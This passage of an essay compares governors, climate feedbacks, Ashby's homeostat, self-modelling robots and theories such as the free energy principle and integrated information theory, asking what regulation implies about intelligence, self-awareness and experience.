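Conant and Ashby's distinction between two ways of regulating is more useful for judging intelligence. A regulator can respond to an error after it occurs, or to its cause beforehand. A cow does both. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But if someone blows icy air at the cow, nerves in its skin respond first, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby call the first way, regulation by error, primitive because some error must always occur. The governor works this way, since the engine has to speed up before the valve closes. So does the climate after an eruption, since the surface has to cool before it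 gives off less heat.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result called the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. According to this principle, a controller that removes an error completely, and still does so if the properties of the controlled system change slightly, must contain something that can generate the same pattern as the disturbance. To cancel a constant disturbance, it needs a stored quantity that stays the same when the error is zero, so that the correction continues. If the disturbance rises and falls once a day, the controller needs a part that can oscillate once a day.

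Watt's governor has no such part, and it leaves an error. A heavier load needs more steam, so the valve has to open further and the arms have to hang lower. They hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. If the arms in the earlier example have to drop from 50 degrees to 45, the engine runs about 5 per cent slower while the heavier load lasts. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell pointed out in 1868 that a device can avoid this error if it keeps changing its correction until the speed is back to normal.

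Rock weathering comes closer to meeting the principle's requirement than the governor does, because the carbon dioxide in the air can maintain a correction after the temperature has recovered. This makes the carbon dioxide an internal model, in the engineers' sense, of a constant disturbance, such as a Sun that has become permanently brighter. The real Sun keeps brightening, so weathering would always lag slightly behind. An internal model of this kind need not involve any intelligence, since a bucket also meets the requirement of holding a quantity when nothing is flowing in or out.

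### A model for every good regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, including the gardener's coin-tossing rule if the coin's results are part of the description. They define both "model" and "regulation" differently. A regulator has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently as it acts and senses, and regulation means keeping the regulator and its environment within a set of acceptable states.

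For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater off when the room reaches 21 °C and on when it falls to 19 °C. Once the system is running normally, only four combinations of heater setting and temperature occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Each leads to another of the four, so the temperature stays between 19 and 21 °C.

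An observer can use these combinations to assign the thermostat beliefs: that the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. Someone with the first belief would conclude, after heating the room for a minute, that it was now at 20 or 21. If the sensor registers 21, the heater goes off and the new belief is correct. If it doesn't, the room must be at 20. The heater stays on, and the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 is still correct, though less precise than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow a regulator to forget information in this way.

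Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that never include an unacceptable state. However, the observer has to decide where the regulator ends, what its goal is and how it pursues that goal, so they say the resulting beliefs and norms belong to the observer as much as to the system. This limits what the theorem implies about intelligence. A doorstop regulates the position of a door, so it has a model too, but it has only one state and its "belief" never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. The theorem applies to both, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

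Rock weathering would have a less trivial model than the doorstop. If it kept the temperature within limits while the Sun slowly brightened, the atmosphere would contain less carbon dioxide as the Sun grew brighter. An observer could then interpret a high level of carbon dioxide as a "belief" that the Sun is dim. Geologists could use this relationship to estimate the Sun's past brightness, but it doesn't follow that the atmosphere has formed an estimate.

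### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed a much more ambitious version of Ashby's idea, called the free energy principle. It began as a theory of the brain, and its supporters now apply it to almost anything that lasts. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, say that any "thing" in a suitable steady state can be interpreted as performing "an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". The argument has four steps:

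1. **Steady state.** The system keeps to a characteristic range of conditions while energy flows through it. Over the long run, each condition x has a fixed probability p(x). Its surprisal is −ln p(x), which is high for rare conditions.
2. **Markov blanket.** Some conditions are internal to the thing, some are external, and the rest form a blanket between them. Once someone knows the present state of the blanket, learning the external state tells them nothing more about the internal state, and vice versa. Internal states don't directly influence the blanket's sensory states, and external states don't directly influence its active states.
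3. **Movement towards the usual.** Random disturbances keep pushing the system into rarer conditions. To remain in its steady state, it must on average drift back towards more probable ones. This drift reduces surprisal. There can also be a circulating motion that leaves surprisal unchanged.
4. **Interpretation as belief.** For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a range of probable external states. We can pair the two and treat the internal state as if it encoded a belief about what is outside.

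The free energy of the title is the surprisal plus a measure of how far the encoded belief is from the correct probabilities. That measure is never negative, so free energy can't be less than surprisal. Under the right conditions, the internal states drift as if they were reducing free energy. A standard statistical method also reduces free energy to find approximate answers to inference problems.

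An unheated garden shed illustrates the fourth step. The air outside is external, the wall is the blanket and the air inside is internal. Suppose that when the wall is 2 degrees above its average temperature, the outside air is usually 3 degrees above its own average and the inside air 1 degree above its own. A person who measured the air in the shed at 1 degree above average could then guess that the outside air was 3 degrees above average. In the language of the free energy principle, the air in the shed encodes that guess.

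Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, note that the argument takes the steady state as an axiom. It therefore describes what a regulated system must be like but doesn't explain why the system stays regulated. They give convection cells, such as those in heated oil, as an example of such a steady state. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, includes the winds and geography of a planet's surface as one level in his illustration of how small things make up larger ones.

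### The governor and the climate as inference

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, applied this approach to Watt's governor, van Gelder's standard example of regulation without representation. They wrote a statistical model of a steam engine and derived equations for the governor in which the arms "perceive" and the valve "acts", both by reducing prediction errors.

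A simplified version shows why this is possible. Let θ* be the angle at which the arms would settle at the engine's present speed. If friction is strong and the arms are close to θ*, they move according to dθ/dt = −k(θ − θ*), where k is a positive number. This reduces ½(θ − θ*)², which we can call a squared prediction error. But we can describe a cup of tea in the same way. Its temperature difference D from the room follows dD/dt = −kD, which reduces ½D².

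Baltieri and colleagues argued that the model of the engine is an observer's description of the governor, rather than something the governor contains. They also warned that almost any system might be described this way, in which case the theory would explain little about minds in particular.

In the same year, Sergio Rubin, Thomas Parr, Lancelot Da Costa and Friston applied the principle to the Earth's climate. They treated the metabolism of living things as the internal states and sunlight as the external state. The active states were changes in the greenhouse effect and in how much light the planet reflects, and the sensory states were changes in global temperature driven by the ocean. They concluded that the biosphere could be described as actively inferring the sunlight. *Resurrecting Gaia* develops this idea and classes human behaviour that unbalances the blanket as maladaptive or pathological.

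Daisyworld fits a similar description. Its white daisies spread as the sun brightens, so anyone who knows the model can work out the sun's brightness from the number of daisies, which in that sense "encodes" it. But adding that the daisies infer the brightness doesn't change any of the model's predictions.

### Critics and replies

Critics of the free energy principle have questioned its use of Markov blankets, its mathematics and the conclusions people draw from them. Jelle Bruineberg, who had worked on the governor, and three colleagues argued in 2022 that supporters use "Markov blanket" in two senses. In statistics, where Judea Pearl introduced the term, a blanket is a feature of a scientist's diagram of how variables depend on one another. In Friston's work, it is often a real boundary between a thing and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane. A blanket in a diagram need not be a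 real boundary. In the shed, for example, the wall is a blanket if the diagram includes only the wall and the air on either side. If the diagram also includes heat from the ground under the floor, the wall alone is no longer a blanket.

*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) replies by distinguishing being a model from having one. A governor is a model of its environment only for an outside observer, whereas a brain that predicts its sensations and corrects the errors may have a model that it uses. On this view, we have good reason to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new, testable predictions that we wouldn't otherwise have made. This test is reasonable, but accepting it means conceding that the free energy description alone doesn't show that anything has a model.

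Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the principle depends on a "Markov blanket trick". The principle applies only to things with blankets, and some interesting systems don't seem to have any, such as a candle flame, whose boundary shifts and whose material is constantly exchanged. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the claim that some systems lack blankets. He cites a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel that, as suitable systems become larger, the probability that they have a blanket approaches one. The proof allows "soft" blankets that aren't completely sealed.

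If this reply is right, the principle applies more widely but is less informative about agency. The atmosphere and the sea are both very large, so both should have blankets, and we would then learn almost nothing about whether a system is an agent from finding one. Ramstead also argues that a model of what a thing believes about its surroundings is equivalent to an outside observer's best statistical model of the whole system. That makes the language of belief legitimate, but we could also leave it out without losing any information.

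The mathematical objections concern whether the argument's steps hold for realistic systems. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai found in 2020 that limiting which parts of a system directly influence one another doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. In the shed, for example, the wall passes through 12 °C as it warms at the start of a warm spell, when the outside air is warmer and the inside air is cooler. It passes through 12 °C again as it cools at the end of the spell, when the outside air is cooler and the inside air is warmer. Even if we know that the wall is at 12 °C, we can still learn something about the outside temperature from the inside temperature. So the wall isn't a Markov blanket, although all the heat passes through it.

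Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none refuted the principle. They said the principle applies only when both the blanket and the limits on direct influence are present, and admitted that early versions hadn't made this clear.

It is unclear how often both are present. In 2021, Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley examined some of the simplest possible cases, linear systems with weak connections between their parts. They found that the required conditions held only within a very narrow range, and that the systems that met them lacked the differences between sensing and acting that living things usually have. A central step in the argument also treats the change in a system's average state as the average of its changes, and the two are not generally equal. Conor Heins and Da Costa replied, much as Ramstead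 had argued, that blankets become much more common in large systems where each part influences only a few others. Their reply does not address the problem with averages.

Friston's own work suggests that, even with a blanket, an internal state can be paired with a range of external states without carrying any useful information about them. In *Sentient Self-Organization*, Sengupta and Friston (2017) simulated an agent and its environment as two patterns of waves, connected only through a sensory pattern and an active one. When the connections were arbitrary, the agent's waves didn't come to match those of the environment. Sengupta and Friston had to restrict the connections in space and time before the two synchronised, and they considered this synchrony necessary for the agent to infer anything about its environment.

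### When does a description become an inference?

Describing a governor in the language of inference doesn't show that it infers, just as describing a planet's orbit by an equation doesn't show that the planet solves the equation. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, argues that supporters of the free energy principle must either treat talk of intentions as merely a useful way of speaking or accept "mathematically-motivated animism". The principle describes a pendulum in the same way as an organism, because a pendulum returns to its most probable position.

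Some supporters distinguish living things from simpler physical systems. *The Markov blankets of life* discusses pendulums on a shared support, whose behaviour depends only on their present state. A living thing also needs a model that covers a stretch of time, so that it can compare possible actions and choose one. This condition makes "inference" more than a label, because having such a model implies that the system can prepare for something that hasn't happened yet.

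It also implies that the system can make mistakes that reveal what it expects. When icy air blows over a cow, the cow produces extra heat before its blood has cooled, so its temperature rises instead of staying the same. This mistake is evidence that the cow's body treats cold skin as a sign that its blood is about to cool. A researcher could apply the test in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* by using that hypothesis to predict what would happen if only the skin were cooled. The climate makes no known mistakes of this kind. It doesn't start to warm before a volcanic eruption that would cool it, and no observation of the climate has to be explained by supposing that it expects anything.

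Nave argues that a system can prepare for the future without having a goal of its own. Britain's electricity control centre forecasts demand and acts in advance to keep the national grid at 400 kilovolts. It also depends on the grid for its own power. But its wires and transistors would stay intact if the power failed, whereas a bacterium's parts fall apart unless its activity keeps replacing them. She compares the control centre to the water cycle, whose processes also depend on one another. Her argument is about agency, so the control centre could still be more intelligent than a governor.

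### Ashby's homeostat

A governor has only one way of responding. If someone reversed its linkage, so that the valve opened as the balls rose, a small increase in speed would bring in more steam and the engine would run faster and faster. In 1948 Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this kind of reversal.

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side. The position of each magnet controls the current that its unit sends to the others and back to itself. If x₁ to x₄ are the positions, then in a simplified form

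dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

where each number a gives the strength and direction of one connection. With some sets of numbers, the magnets return to the centre after a push. With others, they swing further and further away.

Each unit also has a rotating switch with 25 positions, which Ashby wired to give the incoming connections random values. The four switches together have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet strays beyond a fixed limit, its switch moves to the next position. If the magnet is still outside the limit a few seconds later, the switch moves again. The switches keep moving in this way until all the magnets stay near the centre.

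Two units are enough to show the effect:

dx/dt = −x + py

dy/dt = −y + qx

The magnets return to the centre if pq is less than 1. Suppose p is 2 and q is 1. A small push then grows until x passes its limit and the first unit's switch moves. If this changes p to 3, the growth continues and the switch moves again. If p then becomes −1, pq is also −1 and both magnets return to the centre. Nobody specified in advance which values would work, and the machine doesn't calculate them.

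Ashby demonstrated this by reversing a connection while the machine was running. The magnets swung out of range, the switches moved, and the machine settled with a different set of connections. The homeostat therefore adapts when the effects of its actions change, which passes at least a simple version of Kenton and colleagues' test. A governor on its own fails the test, as a thermostat does.

Ashby doubted that any machine strictly changes its own rules, even though the homeostat seems to. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* explains that he defined a system's organisation as the rule that turns its present state into its next one, and that he argued in 1962 that there is no such thing as self-organisation. If we include the positions of the homeostat's switches in its state, a single fixed rule covers both the magnets and the switches, just as we can redescribe a Class III system in Kagan and colleagues'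 hierarchy as Class II. Under either description, though, the homeostat recovers from a reversed connection, unlike the governor.

The homeostat has no memory of past solutions. Suppose that an experimenter reverses a connection, lets the machine settle, and then restores the original connection. If the new settings no longer work, the machine has to search again, because it has kept only its present switch positions and can't return to the ones that worked before. An animal that had learned to cope with each situation could switch between two habits. Nave recalls that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter mocked the homeostat as a "sleeping machine" because it did nothing until someone disturbed it.

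Random search also takes too long on large problems unless the system can keep partial successes. Suppose a task needs 20 coins to land heads. Throwing all of them again after each failure would take about a million rounds on average, while keeping the heads and throwing only the tails again would take about six. Ashby used a similar comparison to argue that a complex system can adapt in a reasonable time only if its parts can adapt somewhat separately.

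The atmosphere has nothing like the homeostat's switches. When the climate leaves one basin of attraction, as at the start of a Snowball Earth episode, it moves to another that the same physical laws already allowed. The closest planetary comparison is Lenton and colleagues' sequential selection, in which unstable arrangements of life, like the homeostat's settings, are replaced until a stable one lasts. But Ashby chose the homeostat's limits and gave each unit a device that responded when a magnet crossed them, whereas an unstable arrangement on a planet collapses without such a device.

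### How many environments?

Ashby went further than most people in connecting machines with minds. Nave quotes his claim that every machine "performs the corresponding act of selection" as it moves to equilibrium. Ashby thought a pendulum coming to rest was a trivial case of what a brain does, differing only in scale. If he was right, regulation is a small amount of intelligence rather than something that requires it.

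Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition from 2007 gives a way to assess this. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. For an agent with a way of behaving π, their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the full sum, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

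Four kinds of environment are enough for a rough comparison, if we count success as keeping the relevant quantity within its limits:

| Environment | Governor | Homeostat | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses have their usual effects | Succeeds | Succeeds after a search | Succeeds within its basin |
| Responses have the opposite effects | Fails | Usually succeeds after a search | Fails |
| The effects reverse repeatedly | Fails during each reversal | May have to search after each change | Fails during each reversal |
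| Success takes several different steps in the right order | Fails | Succeeds only by luck | Fails |

The governor does better than the homeostat in the environment Watt built it for, because it doesn't have to search, but the homeostat does better across the first three environments. Neither would do well over the whole range, which includes games, mazes and every other task that a program could generate. A machine that stored its solutions and reused them in the right situations would score higher than either.

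Under this definition, even something that always does the same thing, such as a brick, scores above zero, because some environments reward that behaviour. In this sense Ashby was right that there is no sharp line. But scoring slightly higher than a brick is a weak reason to call a governor intelligent. The definition also assumes a goal, because each environment comes with its own reward. To score the climate, someone must first decide that a steady temperature counts as success, but whether the climate has any goal is the point in dispute.

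The claim that success in many environments requires a model has better support. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent which can reach a wide enough variety of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned to predict its environment. Anyone who knew how the agent would act for each goal could recover its predictions from its choices. The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment. The proof supports something close to Conant and Ashby's conclusion about brains, but only for systems with many goals. It doesn't apply to a governor, which has at most one.

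Winds carry heat from warmer regions to colder ones on Earth, Mars and Titan, even though these worlds differ greatly in sunlight, size and rotation. Someone could argue that this shows atmospheres succeeding in many environments, but heat that reaches a cold region warms it on all three worlds, so all three belong to the first row of the table. If arriving heat cooled those regions instead, the winds would probably increase the temperature difference, whereas Ashby's four magnets would respond to a similar reversal by starting to search for another way to settle.

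## A robot that models its own body: does self-regulation imply self-awareness?

Ashby's homeostat changes its own connections when its magnets move too far, but it contains no representation of itself. "Self-regulating" means only that the regulation doesn't come from outside the system, so whether the word applies depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A house with a thermostat regulates its own temperature. If an engineer controls the same heating from an office across town, the house no longer regulates itself, though the house and the office together still do. Moving the controls doesn't change whether anything is aware of itself.

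Self-awareness also takes more than being aware of something that happens to be oneself. The physicist Ernst Mach once boarded a bus, tired after a night on a train, and mistook his reflection in a large mirror for a shabby-looking schoolmaster getting on at the other end. He saw himself and judged his own appearance, but he didn't think of the man as himself until he realised his mistake.

People use "self-awareness" for several abilities, and often confuse them with having experience:

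- A creature or machine has a model of its own body if something inside it corresponds to the body's shape and position and helps to guide its movements. People rely on one when they touch their noses in the dark.
- It recognises itself if it can tell that a particular thing, such as a figure in a mirror, is itself.
- It knows its own mental states if it can tell, for example, that it is unsure where the keys are.
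- It has experience if there is something it is like to be it, as when it feels pain.

Hu, Lin and Lipson note in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023) that chimpanzees and orang-utans recognise themselves in mirrors, while most other primates keep treating the reflection as another animal. A monkey that fails the mirror test can still judge a leap between branches, so it presumably has a good model of its body. Few people doubt that it can feel pain.

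### A robot that works out its own shape

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a robot with the first of these abilities and described it in *Resilient Machines* (2006). It had four legs, eight motorised joints, a sensor for each joint's angle and two for the tilt of its body. Its program started with no information about the robot's shape except that eight limb parts fitted together in some flat arrangement, which could have been a chain or a branching tree.

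The robot then repeated a cycle:

1. It moved its joints, at random the first time, and recorded how its body tilted.
2. A search program produced 15 candidate models. Each was a simulated body that would have tilted in roughly the same way.
3. The program looked for a movement about which the candidates disagreed as much as possible.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the result to improve the candidates.

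Suppose one candidate model has a certain leg on the left of the body and another has it on the right. Pushing down with that leg would tilt the two simulated bodies in opposite directions, so the real robot's tilt after a single push would be strong evidence against one of them. After 16 cycles, the program tested different ways of walking in the most accurate model, and the physical robot then used the best of these gaits.

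Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that chose movements at random. In one, the robot made all 16 movements before any modelling began, and in the other it alternated between moving and modelling. All three methods used a similar amount of computation, roughly 250,000 simulations per experiment, and the researchers ran each method 30 times. They then shortened one leg and ran each method another 30 times, starting from the best model so far. At this stage the program could change only the sizes of the parts, not their arrangement.

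| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements between rounds of modelling | Movements chosen using the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct arrangement of parts | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average error of the model before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Even the best method got the arrangement wrong more often than right, and the difference between 13 successes and 8 could easily be due to chance. The differences in average error are much too large to be due to chance, given how little the results varied.

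To make the robot walk, Bongard and colleagues used a model from the one experiment, out of 30, whose candidate models agreed best. They chose by agreement because the robot could not compare a model with its true shape. Agreement was a moderately good guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.425 between disagreement and error. The 30 gaits they generated from that model mostly moved the real robot forward, though not exactly as far as predicted, while 30 random gaits showed no such trend. After the damage, a revised model produced a new gait that kept the robot moving forward. The evidence for this is weaker, since the paper illustrates the new gait with an example and has no similar comparison with random gaits.

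A robot can also recover without any self-model, by trying gaits on its real body until one works, much as the homeostat tries its switches. Bongard and colleagues say this takes hundreds or thousands of physical tests. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover couldn't risk so many, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His robot made 16 exploratory movements and did the rest of its search on simulated bodies.

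Later robots have learned to model themselves from camera images. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that detects damage when its model fits its body much worse than before. It then identifies the kind of change and retrains the model on a few new observations. In *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022), a legged robot's camera shows its surroundings instead of its body. When researchers replaced the robot's right hind leg with a damaged one, the model no longer predicted how the robot moved, and the robot retrained it until the predictions matched again.

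Hu and colleagues used a robot arm with four joints and one ordinary camera. Given the joint angles and a point in space, the arm's model predicts whether the arm would occupy that point. After learning from 10,000 images, the arm could use the model to trace a spiral and to reach around obstacles. When a part was bent, the predicted images differed from the real ones, and further training reduced the difference.

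Hu and colleagues compare the arm to a person learning from a mirror, but software picks out the arm in each image by its colour, so the designers have already decided which object is the robot. The arm has a detailed model of its own body but lacks a chimpanzee's ability to recognise itself in a mirror.

### What the storm lacks

Just after the 2006 robot loses part of a leg, its model still has a full-length leg, so the robot misrepresents its own body. It can detect the error because its movements no longer have the predicted effects, and it can then revise the model. It also uses the model to compare movements it hasn't yet made.

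A hurricane also changes shape, as when an outer eyewall replaces an inner one. But it has no record of its shape that could go out of date, so it can't be wrong about its shape. Forecasters have such a record in their computers and can use it to work out what the storm would do over cooler water. This model isn't part of the storm, and the winds would blow the same way without it.

Having a self-model doesn't show that the robot has any experience. The model consists of the sizes and connections of some limb parts, with a program that calculates how such a body would move. An engineer could run the same program on a laptop to study the robot, and nobody would conclude that the laptop felt it had a body. It is a self-model in the robot because the robot uses it to control the body it describes. This explains the robot's ability to walk after an injury. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*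 (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers calls explaining abilities the "easy" part of the subject, even though it may take a century or two. The hard part is explaining why any of this processing comes with experience.

Some philosophers think experience is nothing more than a certain kind of self-modelling, but they would still have to say which kind. Hu and colleagues' model takes up 333 kilobytes, less than most phone photographs, and represents only where the robot's arm is.

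### Friston's virus and vegan

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, asks whether self-organisation is enough for self-consciousness. He suggests thinking of consciousness as a process, like the weather, rather than a state or a thing. But most of his argument is about why systems like the weather are not conscious.

Friston starts from his free energy principle, which lets us describe anything that keeps returning to characteristic states as inferring the causes of what affects it. This description fits a drop of oil in water, which keeps a size we can measure repeatedly, but not a drop of ink, which spreads out and soon leaves nothing to measure. It also fits a virus, natural selection and a person. If this kind of inference were enough for consciousness, all of them would be conscious, as would the oil. Friston thinks a virus clearly differs from a vegan, and he looks for what else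 the vegan has.

His answer depends on the order of events. An action comes before its consequences, so a system can infer what its action will lead to only if it has a model that reaches into the future. The model also has to reach into the past, because the present must fall within the stretch of time it covers. Friston calls this temporal thickness. A system with a thick model can simulate several futures, one for each possible action, and choose the action whose results it expects to be least surprising. (Being cold, hungry or dead counts as surprising in this technical sense, because it isn't a condition in which living people are usually found.)

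This gives him a reason to deny that evolution is conscious. Natural selection also favours some alternatives over others, but these are real organisms competing in the present. The vegan selects among possibilities inside herself before any of them has happened. A hurricane selects in neither way, since its winds and pressures at each moment produce the next state.

Friston claims that consciousness of this kind already involves self-consciousness, because the simulated futures depend on what the conscious system itself does. He adds that the idea of a self needs a contrast with others. A creature that lives among creatures like itself has to work out whether it or one of them caused what it just felt.

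As evidence, Friston points out that unconscious people respond only with reflexes, which deal with the here and now. Researchers who look for signs of awareness in unresponsive patients sometimes ask them to imagine playing tennis, which means simulating an action without performing it. This fits Friston's view but supports it only weakly, because the patients can't move or speak, so researchers need a task that shows up on a brain scan, whatever consciousness turns out to be.

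Bongard's robot is a more awkward case because it simulates the results of actions it hasn't taken, and even chooses movements to reduce uncertainty about its own body. If temporal thickness were sufficient for consciousness, the robot would be conscious to some degree, and so would a chess program that looks many moves ahead. Friston could deny that the robot is self-conscious, since he makes distinguishing oneself from others a condition for self-consciousness and the robot can't do this. But a creature that fails to meet that condition could still feel pain. It is also doubtful that temporal thickness is necessary for experience, since someone who has just stubbed a toe feels pain but may not be comparing possible futures.

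Friston also suggests that an unconscious version of himself could never have raised the hard problem, because it couldn't ask "what if" questions. But the imaginary being in Chalmers's argument processes information exactly as a person does, so it can ask hypothetical questions even though it has no experience. Friston has ruled out a much simpler being. His argument therefore gives a better reason to deny that storms are self-aware than to conclude that everything that plans is.

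### Grading goals by how far ahead they reach

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, grade kinds of goal-direction by temporal depth. They build on Mayr's distinction between processes that merely follow natural laws and those that a programme guides. At the bottom of their scale is a cooling cup of tea, which they allow is goal-directed in a basic sense, though nobody needs to credit it with expectations. They put evolution in the same broad class. Animals that prepare for what is coming are higher up, and so are people who compare the likely results of several actions. A goal in this fuller sense is a future state that someone intends and that may never come about, so "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

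Their example of the fuller kind is a person deciding what to do about tea that may be too hot. She compares actions by their expected free energy:

expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

The penalty for an outcome is its surprisal, which is high for conditions she is rarely in. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the tea is scalding. A pleasant mouthful has a surprisal of 1 bit, going without a drink 2 bits, a slight sting 3 bits and a burnt mouth 6 bits. Either a gulp or a sip would tell her whether the tea is scalding, and that information is worth 1 bit.

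| Action | Expected cost (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulp | (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Sip | (3 + 1)/2 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sipping the tea and leaving it would turn out equally well on average, but she sips because she will learn something. Neither the tea nor a storm contains anything that compares options in this way.

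Beni and Friston call the shallow processes Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the present one. That property alone can't set shallow processes apart, because we can count the tea drinker's memories and plans as part of her present state, just as Ashby did with the homeostat's switch positions.

It is more useful to ask whether something in the system represents the result of an action before the action happens. Experiments can test this. In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less. The lever no longer delivered pellets, so pressing it couldn't have taught them anything new about the food. They must have connected the lever with the food it would bring. Beni and Friston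 don't calculate the temporal depth of any real system, so for now their scale ranks systems roughly but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

### Could a thermostat have experiences?

A system might have experience without meeting any of Friston's conditions. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, suggests that experience may accompany information wherever a physical system contains it. If so, a thermostat with three states, which lead to heating, cooling or neither, would have three different experiences. He first compares them to seeing nothing but black, white or grey, then says they would be simpler than that. He doesn't think the thermostat would be intelligent or self-conscious, or that it could think, so on his view it could have experience without self-awareness.

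Chalmers's main argument moves down a scale of complexity. Mice may have little sense of self, but they perceive a great deal, and it is natural to think they have experiences. Fish and slugs make fewer distinctions and presumably have simpler experiences. He sees no natural point at which experience would vanish before we reach something that makes only one or two distinctions. If there were such a point, adding one element to an unconscious system would make it conscious, which seems arbitrary. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, he adds that the obvious ways of drawing a line exclude too much. Requiring that a system can report its experiences, for example, would exclude dogs and cats, which surely have some.

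Sharp thresholds in nature needn't be arbitrary, however. A heated iron magnet loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, and physicists can explain this by how its atoms interact. Chalmers would reply that no physical explanation of this kind could explain experience. He thinks experience is a fundamental property, and he expects fundamental properties to be widespread. The case that a thermostat has experience therefore rests largely on his view that physics can't explain consciousness. He is much more confident of that view than he is that thermostats have experience, and he considers restricting the link between information and experience to information that a system amplifies, or to certain kinds of causation.

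### Integrated information and the idle grid

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory has a restriction of this sort. According to the theory, a system's consciousness depends on Φ (phi), the amount of information the system has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately.

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a simplified way to calculate Φ. He divides the system into two groups, A and B, sets A at random, and measures in bits how uncertain this makes the next state of B. He then does the same in the other direction and adds the results. Φ is the total for whichever division gives the least connection between the groups, with an adjustment for groups of unequal size.

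Suppose two lamps each copy the other's state once a second. Setting either one at random makes the other's next state uncertain by one bit, so Φ is 2 bits. If each lamp kept its own state, Φ would be zero. A thermostat has a small Φ, and Tononi accepts that it has a correspondingly small amount of consciousness. Ordinary electronic devices have a low Φ for their size, because engineers build them from fairly separate modules. Under the theory, a self-modelling robot would therefore have little consciousness, whatever its model described.

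Aaronson objects that some systems with a huge Φ do nothing remarkable. His first example is a type of calculation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors. An even simpler one is a square grid of XOR gates, electronic parts whose output is 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1. Each gate is connected only to its neighbours. A cut through the middle of a grid of n gates has about √n gates along it, and Φ is about √n. A million gates therefore give a Φ of about a thousand, and a big enough grid has a higher Φ than the brain, however large the brain's is.

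Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi accepts this result and holds that the grid would be conscious. Pruss (2024) points out in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory* that the grid would have a large Φ even if every gate stayed at 0.

Aaronson thinks agreement with common sense about clear cases is almost the only test of such a theory, since nobody can measure consciousness directly. Tononi's answer is consistent, but accepting it means giving up that test for grids. His supporters can appeal to evidence from people, who can say when they are conscious, but that evidence doesn't show whether the same formula applies to a sheet of idle gates.

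Applying the theory to the atmosphere would require splitting the air into units, listing their possible states and specifying how each state leads to the next. Air directly affects the air beside it, so the atmosphere resembles Aaronson's grid more than a thermostat, and its Φ might be large. The value would depend on the size of the units and the length of the time steps. It could not be calculated by checking every division, because the number of divisions doubles with each extra unit. With only 300 units, there are more divisions than atoms in the observable universe.

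A large Φ would still not be enough to make a system conscious. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes the theory's exclusion rule, under which a group becomes conscious only if its Φ exceeds that of its members, who then lose their own consciousness. If a single thunderstorm had a higher Φ than the whole atmosphere, the atmosphere would not be conscious. Nor could the Earth as a whole be a conscious Gaia on this theory, because the people on it are conscious, and they would not be if the planet had a higher Φ than they do.

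### Broadcasting, higher-order thoughts and bodily needs

According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, consciousness depends on how a system uses information. Many specialised processes in the brain work unconsciously and compete for access to a shared workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the other processes, including memory, speech and planning. For example, someone who hears her name across a noisy room can turn round, reply and remember it the next day.

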